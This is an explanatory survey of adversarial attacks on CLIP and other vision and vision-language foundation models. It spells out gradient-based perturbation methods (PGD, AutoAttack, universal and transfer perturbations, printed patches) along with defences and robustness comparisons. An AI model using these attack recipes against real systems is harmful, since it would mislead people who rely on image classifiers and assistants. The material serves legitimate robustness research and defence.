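# Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision and Vision-Language Foundation Models

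## Vision foundation models and adversarial examples

A vision foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on a broad collection of images, often with accompanying text, and reused for many tasks, such as sorting photographs, finding and outlining objects, and answering questions about a scene. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is among the best known, and many later systems use its image encoder. As with earlier image classifiers, attackers can often make these models give a wrong answer by altering an image in ways a person would hardly notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in neural networks since 2013, for most of that time on classifiers with a fixed list of categories. Foundation models change the problem somewhat because many products may use the same encoder, and an attack on it may affect them all.

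### How CLIP links pictures to words

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Both vectors have the same number of entries, so one can compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both networks from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet.

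Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Of the N × N results, only N belong to true pairs. Training pushes those up and the other N² − N down, which is why the method has the name contrastive. If sᵢⱼ stands for the cosine similarity between image i and text j, the loss on the image side is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

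The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption among all N in the batch. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly small differences between scores affect that probability. The full loss averages this term with the corresponding term for matching each text to its image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model has to pick each match from 32,768 candidates.

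A model trained this way can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector. CLIP then assigns the image to the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. This matched a well-known classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. They also found CLIP quite weak on satellite images and German traffic signs.

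The caption that best matches an image can still have a low similarity score. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 between an image and the caption naming its category, over 10,000 ImageNet images. The right caption still ranks first because the wrong ones score even lower. To get a photograph of a dog classified as a truck, an attacker therefore only has to make the truck caption score higher than the dog caption, which doesn't require a strong resemblance to a truck.

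### How an assistant uses the encoder

Multimodal assistants take an image and a question as input and reply in text. Most of the open research on attacking them targets the design of LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built in *Visual Instruction Tuning* by connecting two existing models with a thin layer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview, still treats this design as the minimal template for all such assistants.

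An image X goes into CLIP's image encoder, which returns a grid of vectors Z, one for each patch of the picture, where zero-shot classification uses a single vector for the whole. A projection matrix W then converts each vector to the format in which the language model receives words:

H = W · Z

The language model processes the vectors H and the words of the question as one sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, a later version, the encoder returns 576 vectors of 1,024 values each, and the projection maps each vector to 5,120 values (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). Later versions also replace the single matrix with a small multi-layer network (*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025).

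Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so the assistant contains CLIP's encoder exactly as OpenAI published it, including any faults. An attacker can download the same encoder and study it. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder's output describes the wrong scene, the model can use only the wording of the question and its general knowledge to counter the error.

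The whole chain is also differentiable, so an attacker can compute how a small change in any pixel would change the probability of any given answer. The attacker can therefore target a sentence as easily as a category, though judging whether a free-text answer is wrong is harder than checking a label.

### The perturbation and the search for it

Write an image as a long list of pixel values x. The attacker submits x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and obeys the rule

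|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

together with the requirement that x + δ remain a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Papers usually give it in steps of 1/255, since ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255; a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by four steps. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ limit. It is a convenience, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that it does not match real-world threats well. Their defence of it is that a model which fails under so tight a rule will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic ones. The reverse does not follow.

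An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that targeted attacks are therefore harder to carry out, and untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. A defence evaluated only against targeted attacks has been held to a lower standard than one evaluated against untargeted attacks.

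To find δ, most researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For CLIP this can be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right caption. Starting from a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats the step

xₖ₊₁ = Proj[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) ]

Here y is the correct label, α is the step size, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. Proj clips every pixel value to within ε of its value in the original image. A targeted attack replaces y with the target and subtracts the gradient term.

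Attacks that take many small steps can defeat a classifier trained to resist single-step attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on adversarial images made with a single gradient step. At a budget of 8/255, the classifier kept 74.5% accuracy against single-step attacks, nearly its accuracy on clean images, but only 3.0% against an attack that took many small steps. An identical network without this training scored 1.8% against the many-step attack.

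PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a model is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

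Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Papers on attacks more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reached the stated goal. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 defended models, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One classifier of small photographs kept 89.48% accuracy against the version of the attack with the usual loss, but 0.00% against the version with the other loss.

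### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and means, and a robustness figure has no meaning without one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute its gradients. A query attack, such as Square Attack, requires only the ability to submit images and see the model's answers or scores. A transfer attack requires even less, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model of their own and submits the result to a model they cannot inspect. Transfer works because an image that fools one network often fools another, as Kurakin and colleagues recount.

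Transfer attacks are the realistic threat to commercial services, but they are a poor measure of a defence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that the same network kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and over 64% against transferred images. The higher figure partly reflects the limits of the surrogate model used to make those images, and a better surrogate would lower it. LLaVA-type assistants fall between the two settings when their operator keeps the language model secret, because the attacker still has the exact vision encoder.

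All of this assumes an attacker who edits the image file. An adversarial patch is instead a visible printed pattern, optimized to cause an error. It can use any colours, but its size and position are limited. People can see it, though they may mistake it for a sticker or a poster. Patches matter when the attacker controls something in the scene but cannot access the camera or its software, as is usually the case for someone trying to hide a vehicle.

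A pattern in the scene has to survive changes of distance, angle, light and printing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, handled this with a technique they named expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker draws several random transformations t₁ … tₙ from the range expected in practice and follows the average gradient

(1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(tⱼ(x), y)

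so that the pattern works across the range and not just in one pose. They optimized the surface colouring of a toy turtle and produced it on a 3D printer. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2.

### Attackers who know the defence

The same averaging defeats many randomized defences. If a defender adds random noise to each image or crops it at random before the model processes it, a single gradient is unreliable because the next draw will differ. An attacker can recover a usable direction by averaging gradients over many draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step against randomized defences, and the robust accuracy of one defence fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

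This is an example of an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. Assuming this much knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have held to since the nineteenth century and which requires a system to stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defender may therefore draw fresh random numbers for every image, but may not rely on the attacker being unaware of this.

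Adaptive attacks are often simple. For example, if a defence cleans the image with a step that has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real step forwards and compute the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using known techniques, although the inventors of nearly all these defences had done their own adaptive evaluations. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which is perhaps slightly too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches through combinations of known attack components for each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. This result also confirms that AutoAttack, which runs the same way against every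 defence, is not an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, and passing it does not show that a defence can withstand adaptive attacks.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best under such scrutiny puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

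Here θ denotes the model's weights, and E the average over training examples. The inner maximization is the attacker's task, which PGD solves approximately for each batch. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the inner search is poor, the model learns to resist only weak attacks, as happened with the single-step classifier of Kurakin and colleagues.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network of Mądry and colleagues and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, down from the reported 47.04%. Some other defenses they tested lost far more, but 44.04% is still low for a network that classified 87.14% of clean images correctly, especially since the images were small and fell into only ten categories. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained ImageNet model classified 63.4% of images correctly when they were clean and 27.6%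 under attack, at a budget of only 4/255.

### Fog is not an opponent

Radford and colleagues described zero-shot CLIP as "much more robust" than standard ImageNet models, but they meant robustness to natural variation in images. They tested it on seven datasets of such variation, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in odd positions. Standard classifiers lose considerable accuracy on these images, and CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap. One of the datasets is called ImageNet Adversarial, but it consists of newly collected images without computed perturbations. Radford and colleagues explicitly distinguished these tests from artificial corruptions and adversarial attacks, both of which alter existing images.

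Tests with fog, blur or unusual styles estimate a model's average error rate across many conditions, while an adversarial attack searches for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who can search for it needs only one failing input to exist.

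A rough calculation shows why a chosen perturbation affects an image classifier so much more than random noise. If each pixel value i changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at that value. An attacker who changes every value by ε, matching the sign of its gradient, raises the loss by about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Random noise of the same size typically changes it by only ε √(Σᵢ gᵢ²), because most of the terms cancel. If all the gᵢ have similar magnitude, the ratio of these effects is the square root of the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which makes the chosen perturbation nearly 400 times as effective as the random one. Real networks are not linear and their gradients are uneven, so the true advantage will differ, but the estimate agrees in direction with the report by Kurakin and colleagues that networks misclassify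 adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

A good score in fog is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker, who can avoid every condition the testers sampled. Adversarial training does not ensure robustness to fog either, because heavy fog changes pixel values by much more than any commonly used perturbation limit. A camera on a vehicle needs both kinds of robustness, and each has to be tested separately.

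## How small perturbations defeat CLIP

An attack on zero-shot CLIP needs only an image, the classifier's captions and a copy of the image encoder. OpenAI has published several of its encoders, so an attacker can usually compute exact gradients for them.

### One step against one photograph

Take a photograph of a dog, with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a truck" as the two captions. Let u(x) be the image's vector scaled to length 1, and let a and b be the vectors of the right and the wrong caption, scaled in the same way. Cosine similarity is then a simple dot product, and the gap between the two scores is

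G(x) = u(x) · a − u(x) · b = u(x) · (a − b)

CLIP answers "dog" as long as G is positive. The captions stay fixed, so the attacker computes a and b once and afterwards works only with the image encoder. One backward pass through the encoder gives the gradient ∇ₓG. The attacker lowers every pixel value whose gradient is positive and raises every value whose gradient is negative:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ G(x))

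The new image's vector, u(x′), has shifted from u(x) toward the truck caption relative to the dog caption. Once it is closer to the truck caption than to the dog caption, CLIP answers "truck". PGD repeats the update in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time because it changes with the image.

When there are many captions, attackers usually increase a loss based on the right caption's probability. Following its gradient moves the image vector away from the right caption and towards the wrong ones. The pull towards each wrong caption is proportional to the probability CLIP currently gives it, so the most probable wrong caption affects the attack's direction more than the other wrong ones do.

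A made-up example shows how such tiny changes can add up. Suppose the gap is a linear function of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, and every weight has size 0.001. Changing one value by 1/255 then shifts the gap by about 0.000004. If the attacker changes every value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the gap, the total shift is 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.0015. For comparison, the average similarity between an image and its correct caption is 0.285.

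### Attacks that need no label

An attacker may not know which captions or even which task the encoder will serve. In that case the attacker can ignore text altogether and maximize the distance between the attacked image's vector and the clean one:

maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²  subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f is the image encoder. The search has to start from a random perturbation because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image.

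Waseda and colleagues compared this label-free attack with attacks aimed at a text. They perturbed 10,000 ImageNet images with PGD and measured where the vectors ended up. They used both the short caption with the category name and a detailed caption that another model wrote for each image.

| Target of the attack | Similarity to clean image | Similarity to category caption | Similarity to detailed caption |
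|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Category caption | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Detailed caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Clean vector only | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |

Each text-based attack reduced the image's similarity most for the text it targeted. The label-free attack used neither text, but it moved the image vector much further from its clean position and removed much of its similarity to both texts. This is why an attack on the encoder alone can harm classification, image search and captioning together. These similarities are not enough to determine how many answers changed, because that also depends on the scores of the wrong captions.

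An attacker can reach every task built on CLIP, but won't necessarily harm them all equally. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) describes a conflict between attacks on coarse tasks, such as classifying a whole image, and attacks on fine-grained ones. The gradients for the two can point in different directions, and existing methods have trouble attacking both with one perturbation.

### What is left of CLIP's accuracy

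Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) first studied how CLIP performs under attack on datasets it was never tuned for, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They found that imperceptible perturbations significantly reduce CLIP's performance on new tasks, and proposed retraining the encoder on attacked images as a defense. Most later papers on such defenses also report the undefended model's results as a baseline.

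*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the smaller CLIP models on 14 datasets with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Average accuracy fell from 62.03% on clean images to 3.06% under ten steps of PGD and to 0.05% under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
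| STL10 (common objects) | 96.41 | 11.33 | 0.00 |
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 86.19 | 14.87 | 0.43 |
| OxfordPets (breeds of cats and dogs) | 87.27 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.83 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.87 | 1.14 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 38.32 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

CLIP correctly classified nearly all the clean STL10 images, but AutoAttack made it misclassify every one. Under PGD, it still classified 11.33% correctly only because the attack failed to find perturbations that would have fooled it. A paper that reports only a short PGD run can therefore make an undefended model look slightly robust.

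Xing and colleagues also ran PGD on variants of ImageNet that test robustness to natural variation, for which CLIP is known. A change of one step per pixel value reduced accuracy from 39.47% to 5.08% on sketches and from 65.10% to 6.32% on artistic renditions. An encoder that recognizes objects across photographs, drawings and sculptures can still misclassify them after a perturbation this small.

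### One perturbation for every image

In the attacks described so far, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker can add to any image. Finding it takes time, but applying it requires only an addition, which even a device with little computing power could do on live video.

The most extensive test on CLIP comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*. Their method looks for a perturbation that turns the vectors of all images away from their clean positions, averaged over many surrogate encoders:

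minimize the average of cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) ) over images x and surrogates i

The objective needs no captions, and it works for encoders with different designs and vector lengths. Computing it for dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so the method picks a few each time. It gives encoder i the priority

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity between clean and attacked vectors, nᵢ is the number of times the method has picked that encoder, and n is the total number of picks. A high Rᵢ means that the perturbation does not yet fool the encoder. The second term ensures that rarely used encoders also get a turn. Huang and colleagues used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, picked 4, 8 or 16 of them per step, and made one pass through ImageNet with a budget of 12/255.

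They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool, using eight classification datasets. Their "attack success rate" is the relative drop in score, so a model with 60% clean accuracy and a 75% success rate still classifies 15% of the images correctly. The average success rate was 69.2% with the pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. The rate for German traffic signs was among the highest, at 89.4% with the largest pool.

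The size and variety of the surrogate pool seem to matter more than the priority formula used to select from it. With a single surrogate, the average was 48.4%. Picking at random from the pool of 16 raised it to 66.9%, and the priority formula added only 2.3 points. An attacker could therefore get most of the benefit by downloading many public encoders.

The test excluded the victim encoders from the pool, but some had close relatives in it. One victim had a sister model in the largest pool with nearly the same design and the same training data. The average therefore somewhat overstates the attack's strength. The five OpenAI victims are a cleaner test because OpenAI has not released their training images.

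The same perturbations also reduced the scores of four multimodal assistants, after being rescaled for those that take larger images. With the largest pool, the loss ranged from 4.0% to 67.3%, depending on the assistant and the dataset. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, an earlier assistant, use the same OpenAI encoder, yet on one captioning test LLaVA lost 29.6% of its score and OpenFlamingo lost 53.3%. The language model and the connecting layers evidently affect how much the perturbations lower the score. *LAMP* (2026), a later paper on universal perturbations, reports losses of 23.2% in captioning and 29.5% in question answering for another assistant, Mantis-CLIP. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that universal perturbations made for image-text search transferred notably less well to captioning and to locating objects.

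A universal perturbation is thus weaker than one made for a specific image. Even with twelve times the budget that Xing and colleagues allowed, it left CLIP encoders with about a quarter of their clean accuracy, whereas AutoAttack had left almost none. But it requires neither the victim's weights nor advance knowledge of the image. Attacks on closed commercial assistants often use image-specific perturbations instead.

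### Encoders for sound, video and heat

The encoders ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind extend CLIP's shared vector space to inputs such as sound recordings, video and thermal images, so that the sound of barking lies near a picture of a dog. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on all three, sampling at most 2,000 inputs from each dataset.

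At a perturbation budget of 2/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 4.0% for UniBind, from 73.1% to 3.0% for ImageBind and from 75.4% to 7.0% for LanguageBind. On a set of everyday sounds, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 10.9% for LanguageBind and from 70.6% to 7.7% for UniBind. UniBind's accuracy also fell from 72.9% to 8.9% on thermal images and from 71.8% to zero on three-dimensional point clouds.

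The figures from Liao and colleagues show especially high vulnerability only for point clouds, although they claim it for the non-visual inputs in general. UniBind lost a smaller share of its accuracy on sound (89%) than on ImageNet (95%). Video results depended heavily on the model. On one dataset, UniBind's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 17.0%, while LanguageBind's fell from 43.6% to 0.6%. The experiment also cannot rank input types by vulnerability, because a limit of 2/255 on the numbers that represent a sound is not equivalent to the same limit on pixels.

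A shared embedding space also lets an attacker perturb one kind of input to match another. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) introduced perturbations that move an image or a sound close to a chosen input of a different kind, such as a text. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found two weaknesses in these perturbations. An image perturbed to match "A photo of an elephant" ranked first in a search for that exact phrase but much lower for "A walking elephant". Its vector was also so far from those of ordinary images that simple anomaly detectors could identify it.

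The two weaknesses are connected. Suppose a detector accepts a vector only if its average squared distance from ordinary images is at most β. Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker who could place the vector freely would still face an average squared distance from the possible target texts of at least

( max{ ‖Δ‖ − √(β − σₛ), 0 } )² + σₜ

Here Δ is the difference between the average text vector and the average image vector, and σₛ and σₜ measure the spread of the images and the texts. A stricter detector has a smaller β, which forces the attacker to stay further from the texts.

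Detection is less reliable when the attacker plans for it. Zhang and colleagues optimized their perturbations against several likely texts and several ordinary images at once. A nearest-neighbour detector ranked attack inputs among 100 reference inputs, from most to least abnormal. The older attack ranked in the top 1% on average. The new attack's average position was 36% for classification, well inside the normal range, and 9% for search, where a detector would still be of some use. A few groups have instead tried to make the encoders more robust by retraining them, as *RLBind* (2025) does for LanguageBind.

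### Why broad pretraining gives no protection

CLIP's training loss has no adversarial term. It trains the encoder to place images near their captions, but doesn't limit how far a vector may move when the pixels change slightly. Xing and colleagues tested fairly directly whether this matters. They continued training CLIP's image encoder on one million image-text pairs from the web with the same contrastive loss, but first perturbed the images in each batch to maximize that loss. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 0.05% to 34.94%, while clean accuracy fell to 54.27%. OpenAI's original training had used 400 times as many pairs without producing such resistance. The missing term therefore seems to explain much of CLIP's vulnerability, though the retrained model was still far from robust.

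The number of pixels is a weaker explanation than the linear example suggests. In that example, how far an attacker can shift the score depends on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which need not grow with resolution. Splitting every pixel into four identical ones and dividing each weight by four leaves both the score and the attacker's maximum shift unchanged, but halves the effect of random noise. High dimension therefore helps explain why random tests miss the weakness. It cannot be the whole cause, because the encoder that Xing and colleagues retrained takes as many pixel values as the original.

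Another explanation is that encoders rely on features that predict captions well but that people do not perceive. The patterns that Huang and colleagues found give this some support. To people, many of them look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text, yet CLIP encoders matched them with unrelated concepts such as cheese. Encoders trained on remote-sensing images produced patterns that resemble those images, which suggests that the patterns reflect the training data. Huang and colleagues also tested an older universal perturbation, computed only on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the nine CLIP encoders lost 50.8% of their accuracy on average. Networks with such different training may have learned some of the same hidden features, although similar network designs could also produce shared faults. If the explanation is right, collecting more captioned images would not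 remove these features, because they help the encoder match pictures with captions.

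## Whether transformers, larger models and more data resist attack

CLIP's training loss leaves it open to attack, but foundation models also have a different network design, many more parameters and far more training images than older classifiers. Any of these might provide some resistance.

### The dispute over transformers

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, so their early layers respond only to small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and can combine information across all of them from the first layer on. The CLIP encoder inside LLaVA is a vision transformer. In 2021, three groups compared the two designs under attack on ImageNet and reached different conclusions.

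In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on publicly available models, using 1,000 test images. At a perturbation budget of about 0.26/255, the small transformer ViT-S/16 had 48.1% robust accuracy. The best convolutional network had 21.6%, and several popular ones had less than 10%.

They suspected that convolutional networks rely more on fine detail. To test this, they computed perturbations with PGD, then removed either the fine pixel-to-pixel patterns or the coarse variations before adding the rest to the image. At a budget of 2.55/255 with only the fine part left, the transformer ViT-B/16 still classified 33.4% of images correctly, compared with 3.3% for a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. With only the coarse part left, ViT-B/16 scored 55.8% and the ResNet 59.0%. These results support the explanation, but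 the complete perturbation still reduced ViT-B/16 to 0.9%. An attacker who optimized only the fine or only the coarse part from the start would probably also do more damage than one who filters a finished perturbation.

The perturbation budgets in this comparison are extremely small. A change of 0.26/255 is about a quarter of one pixel-value step, so rounding would erase it when the attacker saved the image file. At 0.77/255, still less than one step, ViT-S/16 kept only 6.0%, and no convolutional network kept more than 0.6%. At 2.55/255, every model was at or near zero.

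Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks that were trained differently. They trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million, each for 100 passes through ImageNet. The two had almost the same accuracy on clean images. Under attack with perturbations of 0.26/255, the transformer kept a small lead in accuracy, 22.1% to 17.8%. At 4/255, both models' accuracy fell to zero.

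Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on attacked images, so that some accuracy would remain at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S reached 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.41%. The gap came from their activation functions. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps at zero. Transformers use GELU, a similar but smooth function. Earlier work had suggested that the jump makes this kind of training less effective, and when Bai and colleagues put GELU into ResNet-50, its accuracy under attack rose to 35.51%.

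Visible patches gave a similar result. In an attack that covered at most 10% of the image with four patches of optimized texture, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, both without adversarial training. But DeiT-S is usually trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and ResNet-50 kept 49.1% when it was also trained with CutMix.

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 network designs for the same number of epochs with the same light image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). The five most robust designs under AutoAttack were all transformers, but the order changed with the type and strength of attack. DeiT transformers were more robust than ResNeXt convolutional networks under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViTs were more robust than ResNets under AutoAttack but less robust under a single-step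 attack.

The AutoAttack results from the first two groups show how much a model's resistance depends on the attack budget and its training. Of the public models, the table includes ViT-S/16 and the best convolutional network.

| Models compared | Budget | Transformer (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, public models | 0.26/255 | 48.1 | 21.6 |
| Shao and colleagues, public models | 0.77/255 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
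| Bai and colleagues, similar size | 0.26/255 | 22.1 | 17.8 |
| Bai and colleagues, similar size | 4/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, adversarial training | 4/255 | 35.5 | 26.4 |
| Bai and colleagues, adversarial training, GELU in both | 4/255 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

The choice of attack can also change which models look most robust. In tests by Shao and colleagues, a transformer called Swin kept 40.0% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD at 0.26/255 but only 7.9% against AutoAttack, which is stronger. Swin was well ahead of every older convolutional network under PGD, but some of them did better than Swin under AutoAttack.

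Studies also differ in what they mean by "the same training". Bai and colleagues let each design keep its own optimizer and augmentation, because swapping them hurt results. With ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD, and ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer. Tang and colleagues trained every model with the same light augmentation, which gave ViT-B/16 a clean accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 75.1% under its usual recipe. They also computed a worst-case score over all their attacks, where 100 means that no attack succeeded. At 0.5/255, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3 with the light recipe and 18.7 with the usual one.

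Every training recipe favors some architectures over others, so a lead of a few points at 0.5/255 could easily come from the recipe. At 2/255, ViT-B/16 had a worst-case score below 0.1 with either recipe. A buyer choosing between undefended models can therefore ignore this difference in architecture if the attacker can change pixels by 2/255 or more.

### More parameters and more ordinary images

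Larger transformers were not reliably harder to attack. In Shao and colleagues' comparison at a perturbation size of 0.26/255, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy. ViT-B/16, with nearly twice as many parameters, kept 39.8%, and ViT-L/16, with about six times as many as ViT-S/16, kept 46.6%. Tang and colleagues, however, found that robustness rose with size in most families of networks, with exceptions among the lightweight ones. Size was also a poor guide to robustness across families. Two convolutional networks with almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy kept 36.6% and 23.7% accuracy under PGD at 0.5/255.

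Pretraining on more images did not help either when it didn't include adversarial training. In tests by Shao and colleagues, two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images kept 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy under attack at 0.26/255, while two ResNets trained only on ImageNet kept 13.2% and 14.3%. The networks also differ in other ways, so the extra images may not have caused the lower accuracy.

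Tang and colleagues tested the effect of extra data more directly by training the same design with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. Pretraining raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet Adversarial, a set of unaltered photographs, from 3.8% to 23.1%, but slightly lowered its worst-case robustness to computed attacks.

A later and much larger comparison seems at first to contradict this. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, including CLIP models, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They fitted two curves to the average attack success rate, in percent:

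rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(training images)

rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in images is thus associated with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Over the range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first formula predicts a drop of only about 13.5 points.

Larger models are usually trained on more images, so some of the benefit that the first curve shows for extra data comes from model size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size stayed at 12.53 points.

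Individual models lie far from the curves. The attack success rate against the largest DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million selected images without captions, was 10.3%, where the data curve predicts about 30%. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets suggests. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the lower quality of images collected from the web is the cause, and they conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. The evidence for data quality is suggestive at best, because DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in how it was trained.

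The six categories of "attack" that Zimmerli and colleagues tested were random shifts in colour and brightness, two sets of geometric masks over the image, manipulated objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style. These tests don't measure resistance to an attacker who optimizes an image to fool the model. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

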